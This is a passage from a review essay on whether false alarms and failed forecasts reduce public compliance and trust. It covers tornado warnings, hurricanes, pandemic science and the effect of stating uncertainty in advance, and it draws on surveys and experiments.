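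Residents can also hardly tell what their county's false alarm ratio is. The average respondent in the south-eastern surveys lived in a county with fewer than 13 tornado warnings in five years. At a ratio of 87%, that means eleven false alarms and one or two real tornadoes, while at 77% it would mean about three tornadoes. A resident could detect the difference only by noticing one extra tornado in five years, probably in another part of the county. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false, and even there many residents seem to have thought some were accurate.

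People also differ in what they count as a false alarm. About 7% of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed thought the term meant a test or malfunction of the sirens, and 2% said false alarms did not exist. In a 2012 study of three southern states, Donner, Rodriguez and Diaz found that people counted watches, warnings and sirens as false alarms when there was no clear sign of a tornado. A watch means only that conditions favour tornadoes, so by that definition there are far more false alarms than the official figures show.

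The survey by Lim and colleagues supports this. There was almost no correlation between how many false alarms people reported and how accurate they rated the alerts, but people who reported more false alarms should have rated the alerts as less accurate if they thought of the two as opposites. Answers to a question about how often false alarms happen therefore partly reflect what people think the phrase means.

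Smaller studies are also divided. Jauernic and Van Den Broeke (2017) found that Nebraska undergraduates who thought false alarms were common were less likely to seek shelter, the opposite of the result in the Southeast. Lindell and colleagues (2016) found a slight negative link between experiencing false alarms and expecting to shelter, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

### Hurricanes, an earthquake and a dam

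Research on other hazards mostly finds that false alarms have little effect. In July 1996, South Carolina officials told coastal residents to leave ahead of Hurricane Bertha, which came ashore in North Carolina instead. Less than two months later, officials called for evacuation again as Hurricane Fran approached. Dow and Cutter (1998) studied residents of the Carolina coast and found that the false alarm had little influence on whether they left the second time. Leaving for a hurricane takes days and a good deal of money, so if false alarms deter people anywhere, they should do so here. But people can watch a hurricane approach on television and judge its size themselves, so they depend less on the official order than people under a tornado warning do.

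Atwood and Major (1998) studied a failed earthquake prediction by Iben Browning, a business consultant with no standing as a seismologist. He had forecast an even chance of a major earthquake around 3 December 1990 on the New Madrid fault, which runs through Missouri and neighbouring states. Schools closed and reporters gathered, but no major earthquake came. Trainor and colleagues list the study among those that found little effect on how people regarded future warnings. The episode is a weak test of trust in official science because government seismologists had publicly rejected the prediction beforehand, so people who followed it closely saw that the scientists were right.

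The dam siren in Carnation, Washington, is the best real example of the effect. The first false alarm came in July 2020, when a crew working on the system set it off. A recorded voice announced that the dam had failed, and residents filled the roads out of town. After several more false alarms, Nautilus reports, the mayor would drive to the evacuation site and find nobody else there. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

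Those residents had correctly learned that the siren was faulty. None of its eight alarms came from a forecast, and no real event had ever followed one. A tornado warning is different because a forecaster has seen something on radar that sometimes produces a tornado. Eight false tornado warnings in a row are quite likely even when forecasters do their job well.

Even malfunctions affect people differently. In January 2018, people in Hawaii received a mistaken alert that a ballistic missile was on its way, and the authorities took 38 minutes to correct it. In a later survey, at least one respondent said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time. In Carnation, the director of a centre for older people said the false alarms had taught her staff how to evacuate.

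People can also ignore warnings by turning off alerts on their phones, which surveys of belief would miss. In the United States, people can switch off many emergency alerts, and someone who does so because of repeated messages about missing children may then miss one about a tornado. Risques-Infos (2026), a French magazine on major hazards, reports more than 73,000 alerts in Brazil between 2018 and 2023. Romania sent 7,158 in 2023 and 2024, about 85% of them about bears. Most of these alerts were presumably accurate, but even an accurate bear alert can lead someone in the next valley to turn alerts off, so counting only false alarms may understate the harm of too many warnings.

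### How large the effect is

The table puts the two tornado surveys that measured past behaviour on a common scale. It uses their published estimates to show how many more or fewer people per hundred would act on a warning if the county's false alarm ratio rose by ten percentage points, assuming half would otherwise act.

| Survey | Best estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | 5 fewer | 2 to 8 fewer |
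| Lim and colleagues, first two surveys | 1 more | 1 fewer to 4 more |
| Lim and colleagues, last two surveys | 1 more | 2 fewer to 3 more |

The margin of error for Trainor and colleagues is wider than the table shows, because their study covered only 17 places. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives an average of almost exactly zero, with a margin of about 1.5 people in a hundred either way. That average is only a rough guide because it mixes different regions and years, but it makes a loss of five in a hundred look too high.

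The experiments suggest that the true figure is not zero either. When Hembach-Stunden and colleagues raised the false alarm ratio by 33 points, offers fell by 8%, or about 2.5% for each ten points. The experiment and most of the survey evidence would fit an effect in which one or two people in a hundred stop heeding warnings for each ten-point rise. Only the casualty figures imply a much larger effect, with between 4 and 10 people in a hundred ceasing to shelter for each ten-point rise, if a standard deviation in the ratio was about 15 points, as it was among respondents in the south-eastern surveys.

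Other factors influence behaviour far more than false alarms do. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, having no family emergency plan lowered the odds of taking action as much as a 38-point rise in the false alarm ratio, and having no children at home lowered them as much as a 44-point rise. Lim and colleagues report that demographic factors and false alarms together explain less than a fifth of the variation in whether people act.

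Observing what people do would give better evidence than asking them. *Mobility as a Hazard Signal*, by INRIX, a company that sells traffic data, reports that vehicles in tornado-prone parts of Alabama slow down during watches and warnings, and that speeds gradually return to normal afterwards. This does not show whether false alarms affect how people respond, and bad weather slows traffic anyway. A more useful test would follow the same towns for several years and check whether people respond less after a run of false alarms, compared with similar towns that had none. That would remove most of the differences between places that complicate the surveys.

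The size of the effect matters for how often forecasters should warn. Roulston and Smith's best threshold of 58% depends on compliance falling in step with the threshold. In their model, lowering the threshold from 58% to 10% raises the false alarm ratio only from 21% to 45%, so for each ten-point rise in the ratio, about 20 people in a hundred stop complying. That is four times the loss that Trainor and colleagues found, and at least ten times the one or two in a hundred that fits the evidence as a whole.

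If instead 58% of people comply when the threshold is 58%, and each ten-point rise in the false alarm ratio makes five in a hundred people stop complying, the same calculation gives a best threshold of about 24%.

This evidence counts against weather services' practice of holding warnings back to protect their credibility. *Socio-meteorology*, citing earlier work by Roulston and Smith, notes that only a cry-wolf effect can justify the thresholds that real warning systems use. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters who are undecided about a tornado warning to issue it, and the evidence supports them. Their advice suits a short precaution, such as sheltering in a basement for half an hour. No study here measured how people respond after a false alarm that closed their school or business for months, and compliance could fall much more in those cases.

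## Whether distrust spreads from a failed forecast to the science

Researchers who study false alarms have mostly looked at how people respond to the next warning from the same source. A larger worry is that one failed forecast will lead people to distrust scientists who had no part in it, or science as a way of finding things out.

How far distrust should spread depends on how alike people think experts are. Suppose a villager thinks the boy watching the sheep is equally likely to be a good or a poor lookout. One false alarm lowers the chance that he is good from 50% to 36%. Another boy then takes over. If the villager thinks the two boys' abilities are unrelated, the chance that the new boy is good is still 50%. If the villager is certain that they are equally good, because the same shepherd trained them, it is 36%. If the villager thinks there is a one-in-five chance of that, it is 47%.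 Some spread of distrust is therefore reasonable. Epidemiologists who rely on the same model will tend to be wrong together, but their mistakes are almost no evidence about geologists.

### Giving up on a model

People can judge a statistical model harshly. In three of the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), volunteers played a business school admissions officer, reading real applicants' files and predicting how each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. In the basic version, some volunteers first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, some saw 15 of their own, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would decide a bonus of up to $10.

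In the first study, betting on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own predictions. But people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's record and the human one, and 83% of them saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. The result was similar when people predicted how US states ranked by airline passengers, a task in which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

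Seeing mistakes lowered people's confidence in the model more than their confidence in themselves. In the first study, seeing the model's mistakes lowered average confidence in it from 3.04 to 2.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. Seeing their own mistakes lowered people's confidence in themselves only from 2.70 to 2.47, a difference that could be due to chance. Four of the studies compared people who had and had not seen the records. In all four, seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model, but seeing a person's errors clearly lowered confidence in that person in only one.

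In these experiments, people who distrusted the model turned to human judgement, even in one study where the alternative was a stranger's predictions. Someone who stops trusting an epidemic model might therefore rely more on a doctor. Dietvorst and colleagues didn't ask whether people also lost trust in the analysts who built the model.

Later work suggests that people don't dislike models as such. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. This is compatible with the admissions study, where volunteers who had seen neither record were also more confident in the model than in themselves, and the aversion appeared among those who had seen it err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, also reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts,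 even slightly.

Feedback helped the automatic aid in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, but that aid was right 90% of the time. The admissions model was off by an average of 23 places in 100, and volunteers may not have realised how hard the task was. Epidemic modelling is closer to the admissions case, since its errors can be large and few people know how hard epidemics are to predict. Even so, the British panel that McCabe and Donnelly surveyed in 2021 rated models as slightly more reliable than before the pandemic.

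### When scientists are wrong

Wingen, Posten and Dohle (2025), in *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, tested whether scientists' mistakes lower trust in scientists more generally, and whether people then take fewer precautions. Participants in Germany read ten real statements about Covid-19 by well-known virologists, biologists and medical scientists, and learned after each one whether it had turned out to be correct. Some participants read eight correct statements and others only two, but the same scientists had made both sets. The statements covered topics such as expected waves, symptoms and how easily the virus spread, but not whether masks or other precautions worked.

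Participants then rated their agreement with five statements about trust, such as "I trust German scientists to do what is right during the Corona crisis". They also said whether they intended to keep their distance, wash their hands, wear masks and get vaccinated.

The researchers expressed the gap in trust as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group differ. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who read mostly correct statements will be more trusting about 64% of the time if *d* is 0.49, and 73% of the time if it is 0.87.

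| Experiment | Participants who read statements | Trust out of 7 after 2 in 10 correct | Trust out of 7 after 8 in 10 correct | *d* for trust | *d* for intention to get vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 1,707 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 0.49 | 0.17, in the wrong direction |
| June and July 2021 | 1,441 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| January 2022, imaginary future pandemic | 613 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 0.87 | 0.02 |

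Intentions did not rise with trust. The only statistically significant differences came in May 2021, when people who had read mostly correct statements were slightly less willing to wear masks and get vaccinated. When Wingen and colleagues pooled the three experiments, they found no effect on any of the four intentions.

This is surprising because trust and intentions are closely correlated in surveys. In the summer of 2021, the correlation between trust in scientists and the intention to get vaccinated was 0.61 among participants who had read no statements. If trust caused all of that correlation, the 0.47 difference in trust should have produced a difference of about 0.29 in intention, but the actual difference was 0.01. The same calculation for the 2022 experiment gives 0.58, and the actual difference was 0.02. Something else, such as the opinions of friends and family, probably influences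 both trust and intentions.

Scientists' mistakes might also have frightened people into taking more care, which would have hidden the effect of lower trust. Wingen and colleagues checked this in the summer of 2021 and found no clear difference in fear or in how severe people thought the disease was. They set the last experiment in an imaginary pandemic ten years in the future because people might already have made up their minds about Covid-19. The imaginary setting made no difference.

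The experiments measured participants' intentions soon after they read the statements, but not whether they went on to wear a mask or get vaccinated. Wingen and colleagues accept that such a brief experience may change people's trust temporarily without changing the lasting attitude that guides their behaviour. All three experiments took place in Germany, though trust in science there is about average. The two experiments in 2021 also admitted only unvaccinated people under 60. By that summer about a quarter of Germans were fully vaccinated, so many of the people who could still take part may have already decided against vaccination.

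The experiments also can't show how much the failures reduced trust. Two of them included a group that read no statements, but the published results do not compare that group's trust with the others', so some of the gap may have come from the good record raising trust. The researchers did not separate scientists who had overstated the danger from those who had understated it, so the results concern errors in general, not false alarms.

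The experiments are still good evidence that a poor record can reduce trust in scientists who had no part in it, since the trust question asked about German scientists generally. Wingen and colleagues conclude that worries about scientists speaking too early in a pandemic may be unfounded. But the experiments tested only intentions over a few minutes, which is not enough to support that conclusion, and they provide little evidence about people who have watched forecasts fail for two years.

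### People who lived through epidemics when young

The economists Eichengreen, Aksoy and Saka (2020) looked for damage to trust that lasts for decades. In *Revenge of the Experts*, they combined records of epidemics since 1970 with a 2018 Wellcome Trust survey of more than 75,000 people in 138 countries. They focused on people who were 18 to 25 when an epidemic struck their country, on the theory that people form lasting attitudes at that age.

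These people trusted scientists less than others did and saw less benefit in scientists' work, but the experience had not changed their view of science as an endeavour. The loss of trust came mainly from people with little science education. *Trust in science during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Reif, Guenther and colleagues, 2026) cites the study and adds that the loss was greater in low-income countries with weaker medical care. People who had lived through an epidemic at that age also had more negative views of vaccines and were less likely to have had their children vaccinated.

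In *The Political Scar of Epidemics*, Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy (2024) found that epidemics in the same years of life also left people with less confidence in political leaders and institutions. People lost confidence in public health systems too, but not in other institutions. The loss was largest among people who had lived through an epidemic under a weak government. Weak governments were also slower to act against Covid-19.

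These findings support the idea that distrust can last and can affect what people do, which the German experiments could not test. They do not support the cry-wolf view, because the epidemics happened. If the people affected blamed scientists, it was probably for failing to protect them, which is closer to a miss than a false alarm. The link between distrust and vaccination is also uncertain. Epidemics bring unemployment and lower incomes, and a country that handles one badly may have poor clinics for years afterwards, so children there might miss vaccinations whatever their parents think of scientists.

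### Losing trust in scientists but not in science

People who distrust scientists often still appeal to science. For *Outsciencing the scientists* (2023), Heyerdahl, Borzykh and colleagues surveyed 7,000 people in seven European countries in December 2020 and let them explain in their own words where the COVID-19 virus came from and whether they would accept a vaccine. Those who distrusted scientists referred to scientific research about as often as those who trusted them. The distrustful respondents disputed who counted as a scientist and argued that political and commercial interests controlled research.

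This fits the finding by Eichengreen and his co-authors that people can think less of scientists without thinking less of science. But people can quote research without testing claims against evidence. Compared with others, people who believed that someone had deliberately released the virus had less than half the odds of trusting scientists, and some of them may have cited studies only to defend a view they already held.

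Finns also distinguished between institutions that worked closely together. Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen (2024) ran five surveys between April 2020 and March 2022 for *Trust in scientific institutions and experts during the first 2 years*. Early in the pandemic, critics accused both the health ministry and the national health institute, which supplied data and was the country's main forecaster, of underestimating the danger. Confidence in the ministry fell early on and later recovered. Over the two years, a growing share of people thought the institute was doing well and regarded its experts as the most reliable on Covid-19. Trust in university experts on the disease declined, but so did the share of people who saw disagreement among experts as a reason to distrust science. The institute's apparent underestimate therefore did no visible lasting damage to its standing. Finland also had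 relatively few deaths during the pandemic, which may have made people more forgiving.

In late 2020, Reif and colleagues asked internet users in South Africa how the pandemic had affected their trust in science. Fewer than half of the 1,541 people in the analysis said whether their trust had changed, and the most common answers among them were that it had fallen or had hardly changed. Some blamed scientists for failing to foresee the pandemic, but this was one of many complaints, which also included slow progress on a vaccine, unclear information about where the virus came from and scientists' closeness to government and industry. One man wrote that the lack of a vaccine made him feel "that science is overrated", yet his other answers put him in a group that trusted scientists highly. The survey took place just as results from the first successful vaccine trials were coming out.

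### Politics as the rival explanation

People's trust in scientists may also depend on whether they think scientists are on their political side. If so, a failed forecast would matter little by itself. People who already distrusted scientists could cite it, but it would not trouble those who see scientists as allies.

An American experiment shows that politics can lower trust without any forecast. The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In the study *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) randomly assigned half of 4,260 Americans the following summer to read about the endorsement and the rest to read about the journal's new visual design.

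Among supporters of Donald Trump, the endorsement lowered confidence that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, and confidence that it was unbiased by 0.63. When Zhang offered articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, 37% of the Trump supporters who had not read about the endorsement asked for the one from *Nature*, compared with 23% of those who had. The endorsement slightly raised Biden supporters' trust in the journal and barely changed anyone's view of the candidates.

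Some of the distrust spread from *Nature* to scientists. Among Trump supporters, reading about *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden lowered confidence that US scientists in general were informed by 0.13 standard deviations, and confidence that they were unbiased by 0.16. These falls were between 15% and 25% as large as those for *Nature* itself. The distrust did not spread to the science of climate change. Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement were about as likely to believe in human-caused climate change as those who had not.

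Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in *Nature* as those who were sure it had happened. This suggests people were learning something new about the journal and were not just annoyed at a reminder of politics. Zhang measured these effects only once, immediately afterwards, so they may have faded.

The endorsement is also an extreme case, because the journal told people how to vote. Zhang contrasts it with an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility. An expert who recommends closing schools may therefore lose less credibility than one who recommends a candidate.

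Surveys also show political divisions in trust, though not everywhere. In the seven European countries, left-wing voters had 59% higher odds of trusting scientists than right-wing voters, and centrists had 15% higher odds. In Finland, supporters of the right-wing populist Finns Party were less likely than others to think that the health institute had done well, and party support was one of the strongest predictors of people's answers. The pattern was reversed in South Africa, where 49% of those who trusted scientists most called themselves conservative, compared with 36% of those who trusted them least. In a 68-country survey published in 2025, Cologna and colleagues found that conservatives trusted scientists less in several Western countries, but that political orientation made no clear difference in most countries.

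These surveys mostly measure how much people trust scientists at a given moment and do not show why trust changed. Republicans and Democrats could differ in their trust for decades and still react the same way to a failed forecast.

In June 2021, Radrizzani, Fonseca and colleagues asked 2,035 British adults whether they trusted scientists more or less than at the start of the pandemic. They report in *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased* (2023) that 33% trusted scientists more, 7% trusted them less and 60% had not changed. Only about 10% had changed their view of geologists, so the rise in trust did not extend equally to all scientists.

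Vaccines seem to have contributed to the increase. When the researchers asked about pharmaceutical companies, they gave a random half of the respondents Pfizer as an example and the other half GlaxoSmithKline, which had not produced a Covid-19 vaccine. Trust in pharmaceutical companies had risen among 33% of the Pfizer group and 22% of the GlaxoSmithKline group. A visible success can apparently raise trust quickly, which counts against the idea that trust only builds slowly.

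Trust also became more polarised in Britain. People who remembered being suspicious of those in charge of genetic science before the pandemic tended to say they had become more suspicious, and people who remembered trusting them tended to say they now trusted them more. The correlation between earlier trust and the change in trust was 0.31. Political views had almost no correlation with the change (−0.01), so left and right moved in much the same way.

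The polarisation may partly reflect faulty memory. Radrizzani and colleagues had no answers from before the pandemic, and someone who distrusts scientists now may wrongly remember having always done so. That mistake alone would make the sceptics appear to have started out sceptical and become more so. The overall rise in trust is better supported, but it depends on when trust was measured. *An anchor in troubled times*, a study of German surveys, describes a sharp rise in trust in science when the pandemic began and a smaller fall by November 2020, and cites research that found falls in Italy, France and the United States. The British survey was done a few months after the first vaccines and half a year before the Omicron projections that proved too high.

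Political identity explains much about who trusts scientists in the United States and parts of Europe, and the *Nature* experiment shows that scientists can lose trust by taking sides. But political identity doesn't explain the German experiments, in which a poor record lowered trust although politics never came up. Politics and a poor record can also lower trust together, as when a politician tells supporters that a failed forecast proves scientists are against them.

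### How to separate the forecast from the policy

Surveys taken after a real episode can't show whether people lost trust because of the forecast or because of what the government did with it. Suppose forecasters predict a severe epidemic, the government closes every school, the epidemic turns out mild and trust in scientists falls by ten points. Everyone has lived through both the failed forecast and the closures, so the survey would look the same whether the forecast caused the whole drop, the closures did, or both contributed.

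Asking people what they are angry about helps only a little in separating the effect of the failed forecast from that of the closures. Someone whose business failed during the closures may remember the forecast as worse than it was. Someone who never trusted scientists may judge both the forecast and the policy harshly. Politicians who oppose the government will usually attack both. Statistical controls for age, education or party can't solve these problems, because everyone who experienced the failed forecast also experienced the closures.

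Researchers could run an experiment with four versions of a story about an epidemic. In each version, the forecast either comes true or fails, and the government either takes light measures or closes schools for two months. Each participant would read one version, chosen at random, and then rate their trust in scientists from 0 to 100. The table shows invented results.

| | Light measures | Schools closed for two months |
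|---|---|---|
| Forecast came true | 70 | 64 |
| Forecast failed | 67 | 50 |

A failed forecast alone lowers trust by only 3 points here, whereas the cry-wolf view implies a large drop. Closing schools alone lowers it by 6, which would be modest support for the view that policy causes the loss of trust. The two together lower trust by 20 points, 11 more than the sum of the separate effects. That would mean that people forgive an inaccurate forecast and accept a burdensome policy, but resent a burden that turns out to have been unnecessary.

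The combined effect is the hardest to measure because it depends on the differences among all four groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting an extra effect of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need almost 800 people for each version of the story, or about 3,100 in total. Wingen and colleagues and Zhang each recruited more people than that. Researchers could also test the political explanation by varying the party of the minister who closes the schools. Participants should answer separate questions about the forecaster, the model, scientists in general, science as a method and the government, since a single question about "science" would mix them up.

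Seyd, Hamm and colleagues (2024), in *‘Follow the science’*, have already used a design of this kind to study what makes people trust experts. In February 2022 they surveyed about 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States. Half of each sample compared pairs of imaginary scientists advising the government on Covid-19 and chose which they would trust more for information. The scientists differed in eight ways, such as the quality of their work, whether they admitted it when evidence contradicted their earlier claims, and whether they adjusted their advice to suit politicians. The other half compared politicians in the same way. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one.

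Competence was central to trust in scientists, but people also cared about how scientists related to the public and what role their advice played in decisions. None of the eight features was a failed forecast or a costly policy. Seyd and colleagues asked how accurately scientists had predicted infections, but only in an ordinary survey question, so people who already distrusted scientists could have rated their predictions as poor for that reason.

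Reading about a school closure is also much milder than living through one. A real-world test would follow the same people before and after a forecast fails, in regions where officials responded with strict measures, regions where they responded with light ones, and regions that had no such forecast. If trust fell equally under strict and light measures but did not fall in regions without the forecast, the forecast would be the likelier cause. If trust fell only under strict measures, the policy would be the likelier cause. The comparison would be imperfect, because officials may impose strict measures mainly where residents are willing to accept them.

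The main practical obstacle is that researchers have to run the first survey before anyone knows the forecast will fail. They can do this for snowstorms and hurricanes by starting at the beginning of any season and waiting, but for a pandemic they would need a panel that was already answering the same questions every few months when the outbreak began.

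## Whether stating uncertainty in advance protects trust

Forecasters can't avoid every error, but they can say beforehand how likely one is, and many researchers think people forgive forecasters who do. A forecast of a 60% chance that a storm will hit a city isn't false if the storm turns out to sea, as an unqualified forecast of a hit would be. Stating the uncertainty also prepares people for errors. The villagers who expected few errors were the quickest to give up on the boy who cried wolf.

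However, admitting doubt may weaken a warning when people need to act on it. Someone who hears that an evacuation is probably necessary may wait, and opponents of the evacuation can quote the "probably". The risk researcher Charlotte Dries called this a real danger in Undark's interview *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024). She pointed to work by the historian Naomi Oreskes and her colleagues on people who used scientific uncertainty to sow distrust of climate research.

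Both sides could be right, because stating uncertainty in advance might reduce some compliance at first but preserve some trust later. A fair test therefore has to keep following people after the forecast fails.

### Probabilities against plain advice

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared candid and unqualified guidance in a game that 240 students at an American university played for money. Each student played 100 rounds, with a chance of losing 100 tokens in each. That chance varied between rounds and averaged 50%. The student could take the risk or pay for a precaution that removed it, which cost 25 tokens in one version of the game and 75 in the other.

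Under the cost-loss rule, a student should pay when the chance of a loss is above 25% in the cheap version and above 75% in the expensive one. Some students saw the chance of a loss for each round. Others saw only advice, "take the cost" or "take the risk", which the researchers had worked out from that chance using the same rule. The rest saw both or neither.

Students who know only that the chance averages 50% should take the risk when the precaution costs 75 and pay when it costs 25. Bolton and Katok call the opposite choice the "siren" action, because it makes sense only when a forecast justifies it. The siren action is to pay in the expensive game, as when people obey an evacuation order, and to stop paying in the cheap game, as when they hear an all-clear.

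| Best choice in the round | Neither | Advice only | Probability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution costs 75, siren action (pay) | 22% | 62% | 88% | 82% |
| Precaution costs 75, usual action (take the risk) | 77% | 86% | 81% | 83% |
| Precaution costs 25, siren action (take the risk) | 28% | 68% | 94% | 91% |
| Precaution costs 25, usual action (pay) | 70% | 87% | 78% | 83% |

The table shows how often students made the best choice. Bare advice was slightly better than a probability at keeping students to their usual action, but about 25 percentage points worse at getting them to change it in both games. Caution can't explain the gap, since students neglected bare advice both when it was to play safe and when it was to take a chance.

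Bolton and Katok attribute the gap to the cry-wolf effect. Advice to pay sounds certain, so it looks wrong when no loss follows, whereas a stated 80% chance of loss allows for that outcome. Each earlier error lowered the odds that a student would take the siren action by about 7% when the student could see probabilities and by about 10% when the student had only advice. Other things equal, ten more errors would cut compliance from 80% to about 67% with probabilities and to 57% without them. Students who lost faith in the guidance did what they would have done without it, so errors weakened only guidance to do something unusual.

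Practice had the opposite effect, as students gradually learned to follow good guidance. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, about 31 in 100 forecasts were wrong. At that error rate, the published estimates imply that students who saw probabilities would have become more willing to take the siren action over the game, and students who saw only the advice slightly less willing.

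Under the same assumption, the evidence has two weaknesses. First, about nine in ten errors in the expensive game were misses, in which the guidance favoured taking the risk and the loss then occurred. The experiment therefore measured reactions to both kinds of error rather than to false alarms alone. Second, the stakes were tiny. Ignoring advice to pay 75 tokens cost a student 12.5 tokens on average, or just over one cent.

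The advice was right about seven times in eight, far more often than tornado warnings are, but students ignored more than a third of it.

In a follow-up with 118 students, Bolton and Katok tested whether an explanation could replace the probability. Some students were told exactly how the researchers derived the advice from the cost and the probability. The explanation had no clear effect on how often they chose well. It reduced the damage from each error by about 40%, while showing the probability reduced it by almost two-thirds. Doing both was no better than explaining alone. LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment, in which showing probabilities raised compliance more than reducing false alarms did, also suggests that giving people the probability helps.

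### When the honest number is low

A siren forecast in the expensive game meant a chance of loss above 75%, which is alarming. An honest estimate of the chance of a tornado is often much lower, and stating such a low number could do harm.

The US National Weather Service draws a polygon on a map and warns everyone inside it, without saying how likely a tornado is. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, which reports two experiments and a set of interviews, compares this polygon with five versions that gave the likelihood, three with numbers alone and two with colours. People who saw the likelihood understood the danger better and trusted the warning more, although the colours caused several misunderstandings.

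When the edge of the tornado warning polygon marked a 10% chance, people who were given likelihoods made more correct shelter decisions where the chance was high but fewer where it was low. When the edge marked a chance of about 30%, they made better decisions overall. In the interviews, people who had lived through tornadoes said they would not shelter at a 10% chance, but would look for more information and pass the warning on.

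Stating a small probability therefore reduces compliance somewhat, even if the possible loss is large enough to justify action. Sheltering is worthwhile for a household with a basement even at 5%, so such a household makes a mistake if it hears "10%" and stays put. But a family in a mobile home may be right to stay put at 10%, and they can't work that out from a warning polygon with no probability.

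For a low-probability catastrophe, it is sensible to give a probability together with advice, the format that did nearly best throughout Bolton and Katok's game. When a forecaster says "There is only a 10% chance, and you should still go to the basement," people can tell that the forecaster has already taken the low odds into account.

### Forecasts that change and forecasts that are wrong

Candour also means admitting that a forecast has changed, which forecasters often hesitate to do for fear that revisions look incompetent. On a Wednesday in October 2016, forecasters warned western Washington State of historic winds that Saturday. By late Friday the odds of such winds had clearly fallen, but they did not immediately downgrade the public forecast. The storm shrank and moved offshore, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

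Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) recount this story in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* and test the fear behind it. Students at the University of Washington advised schools on whether to close for snow. They saw Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts for Wednesday, made their decision, learned how much snow had fallen and rated their trust from 1 to 6. In some rounds the forecast changed between Monday and Tuesday, and in some Tuesday's forecast was wrong. The table gives each loss of trust as an effect size, *d*, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

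| Experiment | Students analysed | Trust lost when the forecast changed | Trust lost when it was wrong | Rating if it changed and was right | Rating if it stayed the same and was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 3.25 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 162 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 3.29 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 158 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

The last two columns match the choice the forecaster faced on that Friday in 2016. In the first two experiments, students clearly had more trust in the forecaster who changed course and was right than in the one who stuck to an error. The third experiment showed the same pattern, but the difference could be due to chance. Its design was less favorable to the forecaster who changed, because the abandoned Monday forecast would have been right in half of the rounds with errors.

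Students also learned from a revision. They gave Tuesday's forecast far more weight than Monday's and became more cautious. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was 4 inches, below the 6-inch threshold for closing, they closed schools 23% of the time after a revision and 9% of the time without one.

Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, repeated the task with 398 students and forecasts taken from historical records. This time revisions slightly raised trust. Errors still lowered it, but slightly less when the forecast included a probability. For each inch of forecast error, the odds of a lower trust rating rose by 17% for students who saw only the predicted snow depth and by 13% for those who also saw the chance of 6 inches or more. Average trust was slightly higher with the probability (3.99) than without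 it (3.82). The rise in trust after revisions is less certain, because big revisions mostly came with heavy snow, when the right decision was probably more obvious.

The same kind of probability had made no difference in the first 2020 experiment, perhaps because it was not calibrated. At least 6 inches of snow fell half the time, whether the forecast gave a 30% or a 60% chance. Stating a probability may not protect trust if the probability is inaccurate. The 2023 experiment also measured confidence in the quality of the forecast, which Burgeno and Joslyn distinguish from trust in the forecaster's intentions.

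Pandemic advice also changed, with much more at stake. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* argues that authorities did not always explain candidly why their advice had changed, so people sometimes experienced it as untruthful. People know that a later weather forecast uses newer information, so a change from 7 inches of snow to 5 needs no explanation. But a government that first discourages masks and then requires them has to tell people what the new information was.

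### Vaccine announcements that turned out wrong

Three experiments on Covid-19 vaccines tested the effect of admitting uncertainty by giving people a statement about a vaccine and later contradicting it. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports one run in November 2020, before most people had heard how well the real vaccines worked. It asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a new vaccine. Half heard that it was 60% effective and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The others heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that restrictions might be lifted. Everyone then read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%.

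After the announcement, people who had heard a range and people who had heard the confident version trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had heard the confident version, leaving a gap of *d* = 0.34. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had heard the range would be more trusting about 60% of the time. Willingness to be vaccinated also fell further in the confident group, but the gap afterwards was smaller and could be due to chance.

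The announcement that gave a range protected trust even though the true figure fell outside the range, so people did not judge it only by whether the range contained the figure. But the two announcements differed in several ways, including the promise about restrictions, and the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

Stedtnitz and colleagues surveyed 2,165 people in December 2020 to test how they responded when a vaccine result was worse than expected but within the stated range. Giving the range did not reduce people's initial belief in the statistics or their intention to take the vaccine, and it partly protected their confidence in the vaccine after the bad news.

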